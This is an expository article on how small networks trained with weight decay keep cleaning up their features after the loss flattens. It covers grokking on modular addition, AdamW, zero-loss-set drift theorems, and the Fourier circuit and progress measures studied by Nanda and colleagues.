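# Feature cleanup after the loss plateaus in small networks trained with weight decay

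## Loss, weight decay and what makes a feature clean

Feature cleanup is the removal of weight components that a neural network's final solution does not use. It happens after the training loss has flattened. Researchers have studied it mostly in very small networks trained on toy arithmetic, because there they can work out what the finished network computes and so recognise what is left over. In most of these experiments, the main suspected cause is weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Cleanup matters in practice because people commonly use the loss curve to judge whether training is finished, and the curve shows little of what thousands of weights are doing.

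### Two losses, and the term that the curve leaves out

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a researcher splits the examples into a training set and a test set. An optimiser then changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training set. The test loss is the same measure on the test set, which the optimiser does not use.

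The networks in question pick one answer from a fixed list, and the usual loss for that is cross-entropy. The network gives each possible answer c a score z_c. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct answer y, averaged over the examples:

loss = −log( exp(z_y) / Σ_c exp(z_c) )

Cross-entropy loss is 0.69 when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 when it gives a probability of 0.99. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73. Accuracy measures only whether the right answer has the highest score, so it can stay at 100% while cross-entropy keeps falling towards zero without reaching it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the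 architecture used in language models) whose final test loss was about 0.00000024. On a plot with a linear axis, that looks the same as a loss a hundred times larger, so whether the loss looks flat depends partly on the axis scale.

Weight decay can be implemented by adding a penalty to the cross-entropy, equal to (λ/2) times the sum of all squared weights, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The logged loss curve usually leaves this penalty out. In the software library PyTorch, *CrossEntropyLoss* computes the loss from the network's scores and the correct answers, with no term for the size of the weights. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) state in their interactive article *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* that their loss plots show only the cross-entropy component.

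The weight penalty missing from the loss curve can be larger than the cross-entropy the curve shows. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with λ = 0.001, and the training cross-entropy settled at about 0.04. They report a weight norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights) of 26.6 for one version of the network. At that norm, the penalty is λ/2 times the squared norm, or 0.0005 × 26.6² ≈ 0.35, nearly nine times the cross-entropy.

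### The AdamW update

Many of the experiments use an optimiser called AdamW, and with AdamW the penalty is not part of any loss at all. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, built it from the older optimiser Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient (the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes). AdamW takes the Adam step on the loss alone and shrinks the weights separately. For a weight w and a learning rate η, one update is

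w ← w − ηλw − η · m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the gradient, v a running average of its square, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The decay term is −ηλw. It depends on the weight's own size and on nothing else, so a useful weight and a useless one of equal size lose the same amount to it.

Nanda and colleagues set η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so weight decay removes a thousandth of every weight at each step. A weight that received no gradient from the loss would halve in about 693 steps. With PyTorch's default λ of 0.01 (*Source code for torch.optim.adamw*), halving would take about 69,000 steps. Values of λ from different papers may not be directly comparable, because PyTorch multiplies λ by the learning rate and Loshchilov and Hutter's formula does not. At this learning rate, a λ of 1 in PyTorch matches 0.001 in their formula.

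For plain gradient descent, the penalty and the separate shrinking step are equivalent after rescaling λ. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that this fails for adaptive optimisers such as Adam. If the penalty goes into the gradient before Adam's division, weights with large gradients decay less than the others. Conversely, Sager and colleagues point out that a neuron with a very small loss gradient still gets a full-sized step, which mostly shrinks it.

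The difference is visible in the trained networks. Sager and colleagues measured how evenly the outgoing weights were spread over the 256 neurons of the first hidden layer. Their measure, which they call participation, equals 1 when all neurons have outgoing weights of the same norm. It was about 0.60 with the penalty inside Adam, where about 84 neurons were nearly unused, and 0.91 with AdamW. So two papers that both report "weight decay" may have regularized their networks in rather different ways.

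### Modular addition and the spectrum of a neuron

Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. With a modulus p, the inputs a and b run from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Researchers usually choose a prime p. There are only p² possible questions, or 12,769 for p = 113, so testing a network on every question outside its training set takes little compute. Each number enters the network as a separate symbol, so the input doesn't show that 4 comes after 3. A network can fit the training set by storing each answer separately, but to answer the remaining questions it needs something equivalent to the clock's circle.

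A hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in the common ReLU design, outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron's feature is the input pattern it responds to. In the simplest two-layer networks for this task, each hidden neuron has exactly one input weight w[j] for each number j. Given the question (a, b), it outputs max(0, w[a] + w[b]), so a plot of w[j] against j shows the feature.

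A plot of a neuron's weights against the input number looks like noise at the start of training and usually like a wave by the end. In the network of 24 neurons that Pearce and colleagues trained on addition modulo 67, each neuron's weights end up cycling through high and low values several times as the input number goes from 0 to 66. Waves suit this task because a wave of frequency k amounts to placing the number j on a circle at the angle 2πkj/p, where p is the modulus. Adding two numbers then adds their angles, and because a full turn leads back to the same point, the sum wraps around modulo p automatically.

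The discrete Fourier transform makes "usually a wave" precise. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, write the weights of any neuron, trained or not, as

w[j] = α₀ + Σ_k α_k cos(2πkj/p + φ_k), for k = 1, …, (p − 1)/2

Each frequency k has a magnitude α_k and a phase φ_k, which says where the wave starts. For p = 23, the case that they study, there are 11 frequencies. That makes 11 magnitudes, 11 phases and a constant, 23 numbers in place of 23 weights, so the rewriting loses nothing. The waves are also at right angles to one another in the mathematical sense, and the neuron's squared weight therefore splits cleanly between them:

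Σ_j w[j]² = p·α₀² + (p/2)·Σ_k α_k²

The list of magnitudes is the neuron's spectrum. Here is an invented example for p = 11, with the constant set to zero.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | Share of squared weight at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 54% |
| Late in training | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 99.9% |

Frequency 3 already accounts for just over half of the early neuron's squared weight. The late neuron's weights form an almost pure wave with three cycles.

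### A working definition of clean

A feature is clean when most of the neuron's weight lies on the pattern that the final solution uses, and little on anything else. For modular addition, the last column of the table gives one measure of this. He et al. similarly contrast a "perturbed Fourier solution", which fits the training data while each neuron still has several frequencies, with a "clean single-frequency solution".

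They measure it with the inverse participation ratio, the sum of the fourth powers of a neuron's Fourier coefficients divided by the square of the sum of their squares. The ratio is 1 for a single frequency and 1/5 for five equal ones. For the magnitudes in the table, it rises from 0.35 to 0.999. It is convenient during training because it can be computed without knowing in advance which frequency will dominate. But a neuron with a single frequency that the rest of the network doesn't use also scores 1, even though it isn't clean by the definition above.

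The definition can be applied only after somebody has worked out the final solution. Nanda and colleagues did so for their transformer with p = 113 and found that it relies on five key frequencies out of a possible 56. The embedding, the layer that turns each number into a list of internal values, had appreciable weight at six frequencies, but later layers made little use of the sixth. Even after training had finished and the network was almost perfectly accurate, its embedding had a frequency it did not need.

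Cleanliness is also a matter of degree, and researchers have to choose the threshold. In 433 of the same network's 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activations.

A feature can be clean without being correct. Pearce and colleagues show a small model, trained without weight decay, that starts to generalise and then switches to memorising, yet still has periodic embeddings. A clean spectrum is evidence about how a network stores its solution, but the test loss is needed to show whether that solution works.

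### The grokking timeline and its two plateaus

Grokking is a sharp rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training set. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022). When they trained a network on division modulo 97, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach that level. That run used no weight decay, though in their other experiments weight decay improved generalisation more than anything else they tried.

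The training run by Nanda and colleagues is a convenient reference for the usual timeline. They trained on 30% of all pairs modulo 113 for 40,000 epochs. Each update used the whole training set, so one epoch is one step.

| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Name of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls fast | high | |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | low and flat | high | training plateau |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | falls sharply | |
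| 14,000 to 40,000 | low and flat | low and flat | joint plateau |

The two plateaus are easy to confuse if you look only at the training loss, which stays flat from epoch 1,400 to the end. During the training plateau, the network still fails on most of the questions it has not seen, and it would be surprising if nothing inside it were changing, since it later learns to answer them. During the joint plateau, it already answers correctly, and neither curve shows any sign that the network is still changing. Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases and call the last one cleanup. This phase is the third row of the table and falls between the two plateaus. Feature cleanup in the wider sense can happen in any row after the first.

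The training loss also does not always plateau on its own. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the gap between training and test loss closed and both fell together, leaving only a joint plateau to examine. A plateau can also be temporary. In the modulo 67 network of Pearce and colleagues, the test loss improved after a short plateau at around step 45,000, just as the frequency 7 neurons moved into a much more regular arrangement. Anyone who stopped the run at that plateau would have mistaken a half-formed group of neurons for a finished one.

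In the runs of Sager and colleagues, features kept changing after the training plateau began. All five networks in one experiment had fitted the training set by epoch 100, when the participation ratio was at least 0.997 and the outgoing weights were spread almost perfectly evenly. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, the ratio had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67, a loss of about a third of the layer's effective size.

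The same experiment suggests the opposite for the joint plateau. From grokking to epoch 20,000, the ratio changed by no more than 0.05 in any run. When Sager and colleagues extended training to 200,000 epochs in separate runs, it ended at 0.605, about where it had been at 20,000. This is evidence against the claim that networks always keep reorganising after they generalise. The features may still be getting cleaner, though, because the ratio compares neurons with one another and doesn't measure what each neuron contains. A neuron could lose every stray frequency in its input weights while its outgoing weights stayed the same size.

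## Why weights keep moving when the loss is flat

The training loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs on the training examples. A network usually has far more weights than its training set can determine, so many combinations of weights give the same outputs and the same loss. Weight decay still pulls every weight toward zero, so once the network fits its training set, the weights can move from one of these combinations to another while the loss stays flat.

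### A network with three weights

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates this with a model small enough to solve by hand. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and its only training example has inputs (1, 1, 1) and target 3. It should learn to add its three inputs, which requires the weights (1, 1, 1), but the weights (3, 0, 0) fit the example just as well.

On the training example, the output is the sum of the weights, s = w₁ + w₂ + w₃. Take the loss to be ½(s − 3)² and the weight penalty to be λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with steps so small that the weights change continuously, each weight obeys

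wᵢ′ = −(s − 3) − λwᵢ

where the prime means the rate of change over time. Adding the three equations gives an equation for the sum:

s′ = −3(s − 3) − λs

Subtracting one equation from another makes the loss term cancel:

(w₁ − w₂)′ = −λ(w₁ − w₂), so w₁ − w₂ shrinks as exp(−λt)

The loss depends only on the sum of the weights, which settles at the rate 3 + λ. Differences between the weights don't affect the loss and decay only at the rate λ, which is about 3,000 times slower for λ = 0.001.

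If the weights start at (3, 0, 0), their sum s is already 3 and the loss is exactly zero. Weight decay lowers the sum slightly, until the gradient of the loss balances it at s = 9/(3 + λ) ≈ 2.999. The loss rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ within about two time units and then stays there. Meanwhile, the squared norm is close to 3 + 6 exp(−2λt), which takes thousands of time units to fall from 9 to about 3.

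| Time | Training loss | w₁ | w₂ and w₃ | Squared norm | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.98 | 0.01 | 8.88 | 2.94 |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.81 | 0.09 | 7.91 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.74 | 0.63 | 3.81 | 0.41 |
| 3,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.10 | 0.95 | 3.01 | 0.007 |

The test loss in the last column is the average over questions whose three numbers are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. It stays high for hundreds of time units after the training loss settles, so this tiny model has a training plateau. By time 3,000 the test loss is also close to zero, and both curves would look converged on a linear axis, but the first weight is still 10% too large. The residue is the vector (2, −1, −1), the part of the starting weights that has no effect on the training output.

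Musat trained the model from four starting points. Each time, the weights first went to the plane where they sum to 3, then moved directly towards (1, 1, 1). A two-weight version, trained only on 1 + 1 = 2, reached a very low training loss after about 10 steps but took a few hundred to reach a very low test loss. With a smaller λ, the training loss settled lower and generalisation took longer.

The model generalises only because the intended rule happens to be the smallest-norm solution that fits the training data. If the intended rule had been "three times the first number", the starting weights would already have been correct, and the same drift would have made them wrong.

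### The zero-loss set

Musat calls the set of all weight settings with a loss of exactly zero the zero-loss set. In the example, it is a plane. In a larger network, each output on each training example imposes one equation on the weights, which can still move in the directions left over. One of Musat's test networks, for addition modulo 11, has 2,816 weights and fewer than 80 training pairs with 11 outputs each. That makes fewer than 880 equations, so at any point on the set the weights can move in more than 1,900 independent directions without changing any training output to first order.

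In a real network the zero-loss set is usually curved, so the weights no longer split cleanly into a sum and differences. Musat's main theorem covers this case. Near the set, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient and any direction along the set is at most a constant times the distance from the set, so the gradient is almost perpendicular to the set. This is because the loss is constant along the set and changes only when the weights move off it. The loss therefore pushes the weights back towards the set, and only weight decay moves them along it. Weight decay pulls the weights towards the origin, and the loss cancels the part of that pull that would take them off the set. The weights then move in the direction that lowers their norm fastest while the network still fits the data.

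The proof assumes squared error, a smooth network, gradient flow and a vanishingly small λ. Musat compared its prediction with the actual weight updates in five of the modulo 11 networks and found they agreed best while the networks were grokking. This is only modest support, because the test set had just seven pairs. The networks also used ReLU, which isn't smooth.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence about flat losses. Musat simulated a network for addition modulo 37 in which the training loss was exactly zero at every step. Each step set the second layer to the smallest weights that fit the training set and moved the first layer in the direction that reduced the total norm. Test accuracy was no better than chance for the first 500 steps and perfect after about 2,000. The first layer started as random numbers and ended with the inputs arranged on circles. Ordinary training doesn't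 recompute a whole layer at each step, but the simulation shows that a network can form the features that solve modular addition without a falling training loss.

### The two-timescale theorem

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a more general version of this picture. They study gradient flow on a loss F with weight decay, w′ = −∇F(w) − λw, in the limit as λ goes to zero. Their theorem divides training into two phases:

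- **Fast fit.** Over any fixed stretch of time, the weights follow the path they would take without weight decay. That path ends at a critical point of F, where the gradient is zero.
- **Slow drift.** From times of order 1/λ, the weights drift along the connected set of critical points that contains this endpoint. At each moment they move in the direction that reduces the norm fastest without leaving the set.

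The first phase gives way to the second at a time of order ln(1/λ), and the drift that follows takes a time of order 1/λ. For λ = 0.001, these are about 7 and 1,000, so the loss stays flat for a long time before most of the movement happens. In the limit of small λ, λ affects how fast the weights drift but not the path they take, so temporarily changing the weight decay during a plateau is a natural test of the theory.

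For linear regression, Boursier and colleagues solve both phases exactly. Every direction that the data constrain settles at the rate σ² + λ, where σ measures how strongly the data constrain it, and every other direction decays at the rate λ. The three-weight model is the case σ² = 3. The two-phase description fails if σ² is about as small as λ for some direction, because there is then no clear gap between the fast phase and the slow one.

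The theorem rules this out by assumption. It requires the critical points to form a smooth surface, and the loss to curve upward away from that surface by at least some minimum amount. The loss must also be three times differentiable, and the training path without weight decay must stay bounded. These assumptions exclude ReLU networks, points where the surface crosses itself, and classification problems that the network can separate perfectly. The theorem is also about gradient flow, whereas AdamW rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the part of an AdamW step that comes from the loss need not be perpendicular to the set of critical points.

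The theorem has two further limits that matter for feature cleanup. The drift heads for a point where no small move along the set reduces the norm, but that point may not have the smallest norm overall. The theorem also does not cover test loss. Boursier and colleagues state explicitly that their result is only about optimisation, and that better generalisation depends on whether lower-norm solutions generalise better in the problem at hand.

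It is also not obvious that a lower norm means cleaner features. In the three-weight model, the drift spreads the weight evenly across the three weights and removes none of them. Networks with more layers behave differently because a feature's strength is a product of weights. Suppose a feature has an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v, and contributes c = uv to the output. For a given c, the smallest value of the penalty ½(u² + v²) is |c|. The minimum penalty per unit of strength is therefore the same for weak and strong features, whereas under a squared penalty on c itself, it would be close to zero for weak ones. This makes it worthwhile to remove weak features entirely when the strong ones can replace them.

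Boursier and colleagues observed such a removal in an experiment. They took a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, meaning that it can be built from three independent components, and trained a product of two smaller matrices on half of its entries, with λ = 0.001. The product could hold up to ten components. By time 1 it fitted the training entries, using large components that the true matrix does not have. From about time 100, all but three of the components decayed towards zero, and by about time 10,000 the product matched the true matrix. They also trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons on ten points from a curve made of three ReLUs. The network fitted the points by time 1, and by about time 100,000 its norm was much smaller and it fitted the curve better between the points. The theorem doesn't cover this network, so the same mechanism probably also operates outside the cases that have been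 proved.

### Classification, where the loss has no minimum

The transformer of Nanda and colleagues and the networks of Sager and colleagues were trained with cross-entropy. The argument above fails at its first step for this loss, because the zero-loss set is empty. If a network already gives the right answer the highest score on every training example, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further. The loss therefore has no finite minimiser, and without weight decay the weights grow without bound.

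*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves a result for this case by a different route. It covers binary classification with an exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy once the network is confident. The networks are smooth, and they are also homogeneous, meaning that multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. The initial weights are a fixed set scaled up by a large factor α, and they are chosen so that the network's initial output is zero. The weight decay λ is small.

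While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction changes the output a lot. The network can therefore fit its training set with such tiny changes, and it classifies like a linear model on features fixed at initialisation. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the weights from their initial scale α to roughly α exp(−λt) at time t. Their scale falls to about 1 at time (log α)/λ. After that, tiny changes in direction are no longer enough to fit the training set, so the features have to change.

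By the theorem, for any small constant c, the network still behaves like the fixed-feature model at time (1 − c)(log α)/λ. At some moment between (log α)/λ and (1 + c)(log α)/λ, the direction of its weights comes close to a candidate for the largest margin. The margin is the score by which the network gets its least certain training example right, for a given weight norm. Because c can be arbitrarily small, the change is sudden compared with the wait before it.

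Lyu and colleagues prove only that the point is a candidate for the best margin. It satisfies a first-order condition, which a poor solution may satisfy too. Boursier and colleagues add that the result doesn't cover what happens after that moment. The result also requires α to go to infinity, so it doesn't describe the drift in an ordinary run step by step.

The 1/λ timescale looks right in practice. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97 by plain gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.002 and λ = 0.0001. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped after roughly ten million. Multiplied by the learning rate, ten million steps are 20,000 time units, or twice 1/λ. A larger initialisation or a smaller λ delayed the jump, while too large a λ eventually made training accuracy collapse.

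They also built a case where the late drift does harm. They chose 32 training points that suited the early, fixed-feature solution but not the late one. The network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, but much later its test accuracy dropped to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking". This is the classification counterpart of the "three times the first number" rule, and it shows that movement on a plateau may not be improvement.

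### Is the loss really flat?

Under gradient flow on the penalised objective (the loss plus the weight penalty), the weights keep moving when the loss is flat because the objective is still falling. It falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient, so it keeps falling until the weights stop. In the three-weight model it goes from 0.0045 to 0.0015, and any plot that included the penalty would show this drop.

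Plotting the loss on a logarithmic axis sometimes reveals the movement, but the signal is weak. With squared error, weight decay holds the network slightly off the zero-loss set, and the small leftover loss can vary as the weights move because the loss curves more sharply in some places than in others. Boursier and colleagues show that the final distance from the set is of order λ, which makes the leftover loss of order λ², whereas the penalty changes by an amount of order λ. Cutting λ tenfold therefore cuts the leftover loss a hundredfold but the change in the penalty only tenfold. In the three-weight model, a logarithmic axis shows nothing after the first few time units, because the loss has stopped changing while the weights still have nearly all of their distance left to move.

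The leftover loss can also rise. It rises from zero in the three-weight model, and training loss rises slightly in a small network trained on parity (deciding whether the number of ones in a list of bits is odd).

Logging the penalised objective is enough to tell whether training has finished if the optimiser is plain gradient descent on the whole training set with small steps. If the loss is still visibly changing on a logarithmic plot, training hasn't finished, but a flat curve is only weak evidence that it has. Neither check is fully reliable with AdamW, because AdamW doesn't descend a single objective that includes the penalty. With small random batches, the noise in the loss can also be larger than the change being measured.

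Neither curve shows which features are changing. If the three-weight model starts from (0, 3, 0) instead of (3, 0, 0), the training loss, the norm and the penalised objective are the same at every moment, but a different weight is oversized. Starting from about (2.73, −0.73, 1) also gives the same three curves, but in this run the third weight begins close to its final value and barely moves. In a network with thousands of weights, many more histories share the same curve, and telling them apart requires measuring the features themselves.

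### Drift caused by gradient noise

Like weight decay, the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can move weights at zero loss. SGD estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, so every step contains a random error. These errors don't average out even once the true gradient is zero, and Li, Wang and Arora (2021) developed a general theory of why in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*

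A loss with two weights, x and y, shows why weights can keep moving when the loss is flat. Let the loss be ½h(x)y², with h positive, so that every point with y = 0 is a minimiser and h(x) determines how steeply the loss rises on either side. The slope in the x direction is ½h′(x)y². It is zero when y = 0, but noise keeps moving y away from zero, and y² is then positive whether y is positive or negative. So x drifts steadily towards places where h is smaller and the loss rises less steeply. For a learning rate η, the drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps, or about a million for η = 0.001, up to a constant that depends on the problem.

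Noise can keep moving the weights at zero loss only if the noise persists. With squared error, ordinary SGD loses its noise there because each example's gradient is zero once the network fits it exactly. Li and colleagues therefore study label noise, adding a small random amount to the target at every step. They show that the weights then drift in a way that reduces the total curvature of the loss, rather than the weight norm itself.

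Label noise can, however, have the same effect as weight decay. Li and colleagues apply their theory to a linear model whose coefficients are differences of squares, u² − v². When the inputs are all +1 or −1, the total curvature on the zero-loss set is proportional to the squared weight norm, so both label noise and weight decay reduce the norm. A falling norm at zero loss therefore doesn't prove that weight decay is responsible. In the three-weight model, the curvature is the same everywhere, so label noise would never move the weights from (3, 0, 0) towards (1, 1, 1).

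Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set for each update, so sampling noise can't have caused their network's weights to change while the loss was flat. At their settings, weight decay acts over about a thousand steps, which is an eighth of the length of the training plateau.

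## Modular addition in a one-layer transformer

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their transformer computes addition modulo 113, then used that knowledge to track its features through training.

### The network and its training

The network reads three symbols (a, b and an equals sign) and gives a score, called a logit, to each of the 113 possible answers. An embedding turns each symbol into 128 numbers. Four attention heads then carry information about a and b to the position of the equals sign. Each head takes a weighted average over the positions, with weights that depend on the symbols there. The result passes through 512 ReLU neurons, and a final set of weights turns their activations into the 113 logits.

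Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs (about 3,830) for 40,000 epochs, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. They analysed one run in detail and repeated the experiment with four other random seeds. All five networks grokked.

### How the trained network adds

The network's key frequencies are k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For any one of them, write A for 2πka/113, the angle of the number a on the circle for that frequency, and B and C for the angles of b and of a candidate answer c. The trained network then adds in three steps:

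1. The embedding turns a into cos A and sin A, and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the neurons multiply these waves and combine the products into waves of the sum:
   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and
   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C
   and add up the results for the five frequencies.

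Multiplication is the difficult step because most of a network's operations are weighted sums. An attention head can multiply because it scales one input-dependent quantity by another. Two of the four heads do this, each at a single frequency. The other two mainly enlarge the embedding's waves at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that the network uses these two heads to compensate.

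The last step works because the cosine of zero is 1, so the correct answer gets the largest possible contribution from every frequency. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. Frequency 14 gives 0.998 to an answer wrong by 8, almost as much as to the correct one, but frequency 35 gives that same answer −0.990. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5, an answer wrong by 8 scores 1.40, and an answer wrong by 16 scores 2.59.

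Nanda and colleagues checked this description against the weights. They multiplied the last two weight matrices to get a single map from neurons to logits, which they call W_L. Ten waves, a sine and a cosine at each of the five key frequencies, reproduce W_L with an error below 0.55% of its norm. Each of these waves picks out one direction in the neurons' activations, and along each direction, a single wave of a + b explains between 93% and 98% of the variance.

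Deleting parts of the network gives stronger evidence than finding a pattern in its weights, because the pattern might have no effect on the answers. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything along those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing. Keeping only those directions halved the loss.

### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the Gini coefficient

Researchers can apply the same kind of deletion to checkpoints from earlier in training. For each answer c, the logits form a table with one entry for every pair (a, b). A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of 12,769 terms, each the product of a wave in a and a wave in b. Only 20 of these terms belong to the key frequencies, with four products of sines and cosines for each frequency.

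**Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything from the network's output except those 20 terms and the constant, so it measures how well the Fourier solution would perform alone. If restricted loss is low while test loss is still high, the network already contains a usable general solution, and the rest of its output is raising the test loss.

**Excluded loss** is the training loss after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorised answers follow no regular pattern across the table, so they should be spread thinly over all the terms, and the deletion should barely affect them. If excluded loss is close to the ordinary training loss, the network gets its training answers mainly from memorisation. If it is much higher, the network relies heavily on the Fourier solution.

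**The Gini coefficient** measures how unevenly a total is divided. Economists use it for incomes, and Nanda and colleagues use it for the sizes of the Fourier components in a weight matrix. For n sizes x₁, …, x_n with mean x̄, it is

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2n²x̄)

The Gini coefficient is calculated from the weights rather than the outputs. It is 0 if all the components are the same size. If m of the n components are equal and the rest are zero, it is 1 − m/n, so five equal frequencies out of 56 would give 0.91. Like the inverse participation ratio, it doesn't require a list of key frequencies, but it doesn't distinguish the frequencies the network uses from those it doesn't.

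Nanda and colleagues compute the Gini coefficients of the embedding matrix, W_E, and the neuron-logit map, W_L. One sentence in their paper refers to the unembedding matrix, W_U, instead of W_E, but the plot's title, "Gini Coefficients of Embed Matrix and Neuron-logit Map", and its caption both refer to the embedding matrix.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

The table shows how each measure changes during each of the three phases of the run. Nanda and colleagues also track the sum of squared weights, which is the square of the weight norm.

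| | Memorisation (to epoch 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | low |
| Test loss | high | high and flat | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Gini coefficients | roughly flat | rise slowly | rise sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

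The middle column covers the training plateau, 8,000 epochs in which training and test loss stay flat while restricted loss, excluded loss and the squared weights all change. Beren Millidge had suggested in 2022 that a grokking network might move randomly among equally good solutions until it reached one that generalises. The steady trends in these three measures are evidence against this. By the end of the plateau the Fourier solution is in place, and keeping only the key frequencies already improves the network's accuracy.

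The test loss is still high at that point because the memorised solution gives irregular scores on questions outside the training set, which interfere with the Fourier scores. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up extending the analysis beyond modular addition, describes the memorised part as noise that holds back the general algorithm until the two are competitive.

The phase names can mislead, however. Excluded loss measures how poorly everything outside the key frequencies fits the training examples. It rises during circuit formation and levels off during cleanup, so the memorised answers are already fading while the Fourier solution grows. Cleanup probably removes what is left of them, which no longer helps much on the training set but still interferes with the answers on the test set. The Fourier solution also keeps improving during cleanup, since restricted loss is still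 falling.

The speed of weight decay is consistent with this interpretation. At these settings, a weight that receives no gradient from the loss shrinks to about 1% of its size in 4,600 epochs, which is the length of the cleanup phase. Circuit formation takes nearly twice as long. Decay alone could have removed the memorising weights much sooner, so the slow part is probably the growth of the solution that replaces them.

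Nanda and colleagues set weight decay to zero to test whether it was responsible. The network did not grok, and its excluded loss did not rise, so it apparently never built the Fourier solution. Smaller non-zero values delayed grokking, and larger ones made it happen earlier. Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, so not every setup requires it.

### Why weight decay favours the Fourier solution

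In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain how weight decay can favour one solution even though it shrinks every weight by the same fraction. They define a circuit as any mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm.

Larger logits lower the cross-entropy even when every training answer is already correct, but they require larger weights, which increase the weight penalty. An efficient circuit lowers the cross-entropy more per unit of penalty than an inefficient one. A network that contains both can therefore reduce the sum of cross-entropy and penalty by strengthening the efficient circuit and letting the inefficient one shrink. As the efficient circuit assigns higher probability to the correct training answers, the cross-entropy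 gradients get smaller and do less to rebuild the memorising weights as they decay.

Varma and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation containing two lookup tables, a generalising one that answers every question correctly and a memorising one that is right on the training set but confidently wrong on the test set. At equal strength, the two produce equally large logits, but the generalising table has a norm of 1 and the memorising table a norm of 2, so the penalty on memorisation is four times as large. The generalising table also learns more slowly at first.

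The simulated network grokked. The generalising table began to grow noticeably at around step 2,500 and then took over from the memorising one, while the total norm fell. When Varma and colleagues raised the generalising table's norm to 4, it never grew and test loss stayed high. When they let both tables learn at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss, without a delay. Grokking thus required the tables to differ in both efficiency and learning speed.

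Efficiency alone doesn't guarantee that the weaker circuit disappears. In a network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so a circuit of strength s needs a norm proportional to s^(1/κ). Suppose the two tables have strengths s_G and s_M that must add up to a fixed total. The cheapest division minimises

s_G^(2/κ) + 4·s_M^(2/κ)

For κ below 2, the minimum is at s_G/s_M = 4^(κ/(2 − κ)). The simulation used κ = 1.2, which gives a ratio of 8, so a ninth of the training logits come from memorisation at the optimum. For κ of 2 or more, dropping the memorising table entirely minimises the penalty. The case κ = 2 corresponds to the product uv of an incoming and an outgoing weight, where the penalty favours removing weak features. Varma and colleagues prove that both outcomes are possible, depending on κ. Whether weight decay produces complete cleanup therefore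 depends on how strength varies with norm.

### Is the Fourier circuit really cheaper?

The simulation assumes the difference in efficiency on which its result depends. Varma and colleagues argue that in real networks this difference comes from the size of the training set. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it needs more norm as the training set grows. The Fourier circuit already answers every new example correctly, so it needs no more norm. Memorisation should therefore need less norm than the Fourier circuit when there are very few examples, and more above some critical number.

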